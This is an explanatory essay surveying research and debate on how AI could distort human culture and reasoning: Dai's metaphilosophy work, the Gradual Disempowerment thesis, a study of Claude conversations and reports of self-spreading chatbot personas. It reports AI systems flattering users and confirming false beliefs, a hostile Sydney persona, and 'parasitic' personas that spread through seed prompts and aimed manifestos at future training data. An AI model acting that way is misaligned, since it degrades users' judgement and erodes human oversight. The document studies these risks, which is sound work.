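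One commenter doubted this, arguing that many people would judge the theory by whether it contradicted their existing beliefs, and that the only tactics that could change their minds would work equally well for false ideas. Dai replied that people might find the theory attractive anyway, or might accept it before anyone had worked out which of their beliefs it contradicted. He also conceded that better philosophy might show that such tactics, or a centrally imposed policy, are justified. That possibility makes the proposal less reassuring, because people would have to trust a defence against manipulation that might use tactics that can also spread falsehoods.

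There may also be no correct metaphilosophy to find, which Dai considers plausible but very strange. It would mean that most of philosophy has no objective or agreed way to judge an argument, even with unlimited time and computing power. He points out that many people call morality subjective, but almost nobody says that this claim is itself subjective. If a long search for a correct metaphilosophy failed, he would hope to at least learn why.

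A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) objected on more practical grounds that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and expected to learn more about philosophy by building a company. Christiano's point about measurable goals strengthens this objection. Philosophy has few quick, clear results to learn from, so it is hard to see how anyone would know they had solved metaphilosophy. Another commenter argued that if there is no right way to do philosophy, people can't leave the choice to AI and should decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand over the work.

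Dai wrote the post partly to ask why almost nobody else works on the problem, and described four people he had spoken to. One expected the first AGI to make it possible to copy human minds into computers, and planned to leave the philosophy to the copies. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy but was too busy to discuss it. The third kept the subject in the back of their mind, and the fourth thought it important but considered themselves better suited to other alignment work. Dai concluded that humanity was far from having the problem under control.

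AI might do some of this work. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog gives reasons to think that it could do good philosophy, although philosophical answers are mostly impossible to verify. Dai treats this as part of a plan B in comments on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). He worries that it may not be possible in time, and that it is much easier to make an AI look good at philosophy than to make it actually good. Developers who can't check the answers may reward whatever sounds wise to them, which is how Christiano expects proxies to fail. In June 2026, Fin Moorhouse interviewed Dai for the podcast of the research group Forethought, and they discussed whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

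### The Long Self-Correction

Dai's plan A is to pause AI development. He thinks metaphilosophy may take at least several decades to solve, judging by progress in related fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he therefore criticises early AI safety researchers for not saying clearly enough that solutions might not arrive in time without a long pause. He fears that a new movement to defend people against AI persuasion would repeat the mistake, because its members' jobs and status would come to depend on having promising solutions.

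One person replied that no achievable pause would be nearly long enough, a view they had held since the early 1990s. Another doubted that even decades would be enough, because people have already worked for centuries on some of the problems AI raises. A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* argued that AI companies wouldn't use a solution to metaphilosophy even if they were given one, because the market rewards other things. Dai was "definitely very worried about" this too. The objections make it doubtful that a pause would be long enough for Dai's purpose, though they don't show that it would be useless.

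In July 2026 Dai named the larger project in *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He argues that humans are too flawed to build superintelligent AI safely, or to serve as the standard to which others align it. People are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad. They compete for status through morality, and flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments easily mislead them. Yet over very long periods they have somehow made moral progress. Until people can justify decisions about the far future, Dai wants to preserve the conditions that allow this progress and prevent anyone from having the power to derail it permanently.

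The name responds to the Long Reflection, the philosopher Toby Ord's proposal that humanity think at length about its future before doing anything irreversible. Ord replied that he agreed with so much of the post that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He too had meant the reflection to come before superintelligent AI, and he thought it should ideally last thousands of years. But he wasn't sure how to give a clear meaning to the claim that humans are bad at philosophy, and humanity's progress over the last three thousand years made him more optimistic.

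Other readers questioned whether this progress would continue. One argued that people behave better now largely because machines have made slavery less useful and cameras have made cruelty more visible. On this view, preserving today's conditions wouldn't produce further moral progress. Another suggested using the values of 2026 as a check, since a society that later adopted values people now hate has probably fallen for some extreme ideology. The same reader acknowledged that past civilisations using such a check might have locked in the rule that wives must obey their husbands. Dai had raised this difficulty with Christiano in 2021, warning that people might ask AI to protect them from *value drift* (changes in their values that they wouldn't have endorsed beforehand) without being able to tell drift from progress.

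Ord wants humanity to make itself safe from existential risks first and then think. Dai believes it can't be safe until the correction is mostly finished, because people might fall into a bad way of thinking early on, or become overconfident and stop. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them. This is plausible for ideas that spread from person to person, but less certain if people think with the help of AI, since existing systems can already out-argue champion debaters, and a pause on building better ones wouldn't remove them.

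## Culture that no longer depends on human minds

Kokotajlo and Dai describe people who use AI to change other people's minds. Culture could also drift away from what is good for people without deliberate persuasion, if AI takes over much of the work of creating ideas, passing them on and selecting which ones survive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument as part of a broader thesis that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well mainly because they need people to work, think and take part. If AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost all of these roles, that need disappears, and humanity could permanently lose its influence over its future and perhaps die out.

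This can happen without anyone planning it. Companies, governments and individuals adopt AI because it is useful to them, and each system may do exactly what its operator asks. Christiano's slow loss of control doesn't need a plan either, but it comes from goals that are easy to measure rather than, as here, from people no longer being needed.

### How culture has depended on people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. Like Kokotajlo, they see these as competing to be copied. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them and others because they exploit human weaknesses, but until now all of them have needed human minds to carry them.

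This need has favoured useful ideas. Recipes, craft skills, money and ways of settling disputes helped communities flourish, and those communities passed them on. It has also limited the damage from harmful ideas, which tended to vanish when the communities they had weakened lost out to others. People have also deliberately steered culture through education, criticism and moderation. None of this worked especially well, and the paper mentions ideologies that drove people to murder, suicide and genocide. It claims only that an ideology couldn't go on destroying its followers forever, because eventually none would be left.

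The argument depends on being able to tell whether a culture is good for people, which is hard because culture shapes what people want. Many earlier societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. Kulveit and colleagues think it is still possible to compare how different cultures affect people's welfare. That seems right for extreme cases, such as a way of life that leaves people hungry or sick. Such comparisons help less with the value drift that worries Dai, where people may approve of the result.

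### What changes when AI does the work

The printing press, the video camera and web analytics changed how people spread, made and tracked culture, but culture still needed people. AI can already produce songs, stories and essays cheaply and tailor them to one person. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, which found that readers couldn't tell AI-generated poems from human ones and rated the AI poems higher. Even when a person writes the text, an AI may suggest the phrasing.

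AI is also starting to pass ideas on. People increasingly get news, explanations and advice from AI systems, and these systems may eventually exchange a lot of information that no human reads. Ideas that AI systems can easily process and repeat then gain an advantage, whether or not they help anyone. Human creators may begin to tailor their work to AI systems, as they already do to recommendation algorithms. And because developers train new models partly on text from the internet, one model's output can influence the next.

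The paper's example is Sydney, a personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. It was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and this material became training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent this. The harm was small, but Kulveit and colleagues see Sydney as an early meme that survives because machines reproduce it easily. People still did much of the selecting, though, because they spread Sydney out of fascination and companies suppressed it to keep it out of their products.

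Cultural change could also speed up. The fast trial and error that Kokotajlo expects from persuasion tools would work on stories and ideologies in general, and might find the most addictive or extreme ones sooner. Societies took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and new hazards might arrive faster than people can learn to resist them. This could happen even if AI selected only for what people like, since an idea can be both appealing and harmful. But AI might speed up defences too, for example by explaining a new kind of scam on the day it appears. The argument holds only if harmful ideas gain more from the extra speed than defences do, which is plausible but not obvious.

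### AI companions as an example

Few people can get unlimited patience and affection from other people, but AI can supply both. A lonely person who starts talking to an AI companion may be making a sensible choice, and the company that sells it is meeting a real demand. As more social life passes through AI, people lose more by refusing to use it. Some people are already trying, out of self-interest, to reduce the stigma against relationships with AI.

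Suppose, going beyond the paper's example, that companions also give advice about marriage. When relatives and neighbours gave such advice, people could often see how it had worked out for those who followed it. A companion's advice can survive because it keeps users subscribed, or just because language models tend to write that kind of thing. After some years, much of a society might hold views about marriage that nobody designed and few couples had tried out, even though every user had chosen freely and every companion had done what its user asked.

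Changed attitudes would also affect the economy and the state. Public opinion influences elections, what people buy and where they are willing to work, and a stigma can make it hard for an industry to hire. People could use this influence to resist being replaced, but only if they still wanted to. Voters who depend on their AI companions would probably oppose limits on the companies that sell them. Those companies could spend their profits on lobbying and media to strengthen that opposition. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI.

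The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. A state that polices AI-driven culture gains power over how citizens understand the world, at a time when it depends less on their work and taxes. Giving citizens more direct control over the state makes it more exposed to changes in that culture.

In a milder outcome, human culture would thrive but matter less. The paper compares this to the Indigenous cultures of North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal in the countries around them. In a more extreme outcome, AI systems would keep alive ideologies so harmful to people that they would once have died out with their followers. An ideology that circulates only among chatbots hurts nobody until AI systems also control money, infrastructure or weapons, so this outcome depends on the paper's arguments about the economy and the state.

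### Would people notice and refuse?

In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual disempowerment*, one reader doubted that the scenario was plausible if developers could align individual AI systems with their intentions at little extra cost. The reader argued that aligned systems should be able to warn their users that something bad is coming. Users would then ask what they could do about it, and the AI could tell them, perhaps by proposing new ways to coordinate.

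Another commenter found this reply appealing but countered it with a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". An AI that serves people's preferences doesn't make those preferences wiser. Someone may prefer not to cause trouble or question a cherished belief, and an AI that respects this is still doing what its user wants, even if the user ends up miserable. Developers could build an AI that favours the preferences people would endorse on reflection. But then the wisdom would come from the developers, and the AI would be changing people by design, so it would have to be right the first time.

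In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Kulveit asks whom the AI would be aligned to. The most capable systems are likely to come from powerful companies and governments, which weaker AI will already have changed by then. For an AI to faithfully represent one ordinary person, individuals would first have to gain a lot of power from these institutions. A comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* proposes that corrigible AI, roughly AI that people can correct, would solve the problem. The same question applies there, because it matters a great deal who can correct the AI.

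A more modest defence is that not everyone has to take good advice from AI. One reader adapted an argument of Christiano's to suggest that people who do will keep their influence even if others lose theirs. If only 1% did, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold, though this would be a one-off loss. This is a good argument against the claim that humanity would lose all control, but it offers little reassurance about a society's ability to reason together, since 99% of its members would no longer be taking part.

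People would also still choose what to read and watch. A critic in the same discussion accepted that AI could make content and friends better tailored to each person, but couldn't see how this would leave everyone completely fooled about the state of the world. If people were starving while the economy built gold statues to AI gods, the critic argued, a politician could win by promising to stop the building. The critic expected power to end up with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians, and asked for a concrete story in which every human loses it.

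The critic assumed that no powerful society would give AI systems strong property rights before it was confident that they shared human values. A co-author of the paper replied that this was the most important of the critic's assumptions and would probably be the first to weaken. That makes culture more important to the argument, because whether AI systems get rights will depend partly on how people come to feel about them. Still, the critic is right that the paper's examples are short and local, and the extreme outcome is hard to assess without a story of how it would come about. The milder claim requires only that people's choices gradually make them worse at steering, which could happen without anyone being fooled about whether they have enough to eat.

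Like Ngo, a commenter on Kulveit's post compared the argument to warnings about earlier technology. The commenter was sympathetic, but thought it would be hard to persuade people of the argument because such warnings had repeatedly failed. The paper's answer is that earlier technologies always left people indispensable. This is a real difference, but it also means past experience offers little evidence either way about what happens when people are no longer indispensable.

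Kulveit mainly complains that people keep relying on a part of society they know less well to solve the problem. When told that workers may lose their economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When told that the state may stop needing its citizens, they point to cultural values and democratic institutions, and they suggest fixing cultural drift through economics or politics. Each answer is reasonable, but the declining need for people weakens all three at once. Another commenter asked why, in that case, modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Someone replied that those who contribute care about those who don't. Such care might outlast people's usefulness, but it is part of the culture that the paper predicts will change.

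### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on AI's unplanned influence. Its four authors include Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. On a test set, more than 95% of the automated severity ratings fell within one level of a human's.

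Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The AI seldom invented falsehoods. More often, users sought confirmation of existing beliefs, the AI supplied it, and they built on it.

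Some users also had the AI write complete messages to partners and relatives, which they appeared to send word for word. A few regretted it afterwards and said things like "it wasn't me". The study found signs in 0.018% of conversations that users had acted against their own values, and in 0.048% that they had adopted distorted beliefs. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and relied on users to mention what happened next. The study shows AI-written text passing directly into human relationships, but it doesn't show whether people's own way of writing or speaking changes.

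In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where users had acted on the AI's advice or judgement in ways they tended to regret. Users therefore seem to penalise the harms they notice and reward some they don't, which is the kind of selection the cultural argument would predict.

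But developers don't have to pass these tastes on to their models. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts how good an answer is and is used as a training signal. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference and had the preference model choose among up to 32 answers to each. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Among conversations that users rated, problematic ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

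These results come from one company's product, and Anthropic's summary of the study, *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, describes the AI's influence in personal matters as helpful in the vast majority of cases. Ordinary, helpful conversations can also change culture. Roughly 6% of the million conversations sampled in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) were requests for personal guidance. If one model gives millions of people similar advice, it could shift what a society considers normal without harming any of them in a way this kind of study would detect.

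### Personas that spread through their users

Adele Lopez's *The rise of parasitic AI* (2025) describes something closer to a meme that exists partly in machines. Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a conscious personality in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. These personas had strikingly similar interests, especially spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness. Many users posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out such a persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files that let a particular persona reappear in a new conversation or another company's model. Some wrote manifestos intended for the training data of future models, and others campaigned for AI rights.

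Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced a persona of this kind. Cases became much more frequent in early April 2025, before the update that made ChatGPT more flattering, which OpenAI withdrew later that month. Lopez recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and some tens of thousands.

This was an informal search with no comparison group, and Lopez judged people's state of mind from what they and their chatbots posted. Lopez called most cases parasitic, meaning the persona spread while harming the user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. Several commenters thought this went beyond the evidence. One suggested that many users may just have been trying to help what they took to be another sentient being. Another thought the impetus came from the humans and the chatbot amplified their ideas.

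Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. One natural prediction is that personas that urge their users to post will outnumber those that don't. Lopez's sample can't test this, because it contains only people who posted. It is also unclear whether the personas spread through training data. A commenter pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4, which showed a similar fascination with spirals, had probably not trained on anything written after January 2025. It may have developed the theme independently.

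The personas also still needed people to copy and paste the seeds and keep the conversations going. Activity fell in August 2025, which Lopez attributes to OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o on the 7th. Users campaigned against the decision, and OpenAI restored the model within days. Attachment to an AI had helped to reverse the decision, though it is unclear how many of the campaigners had such a persona.
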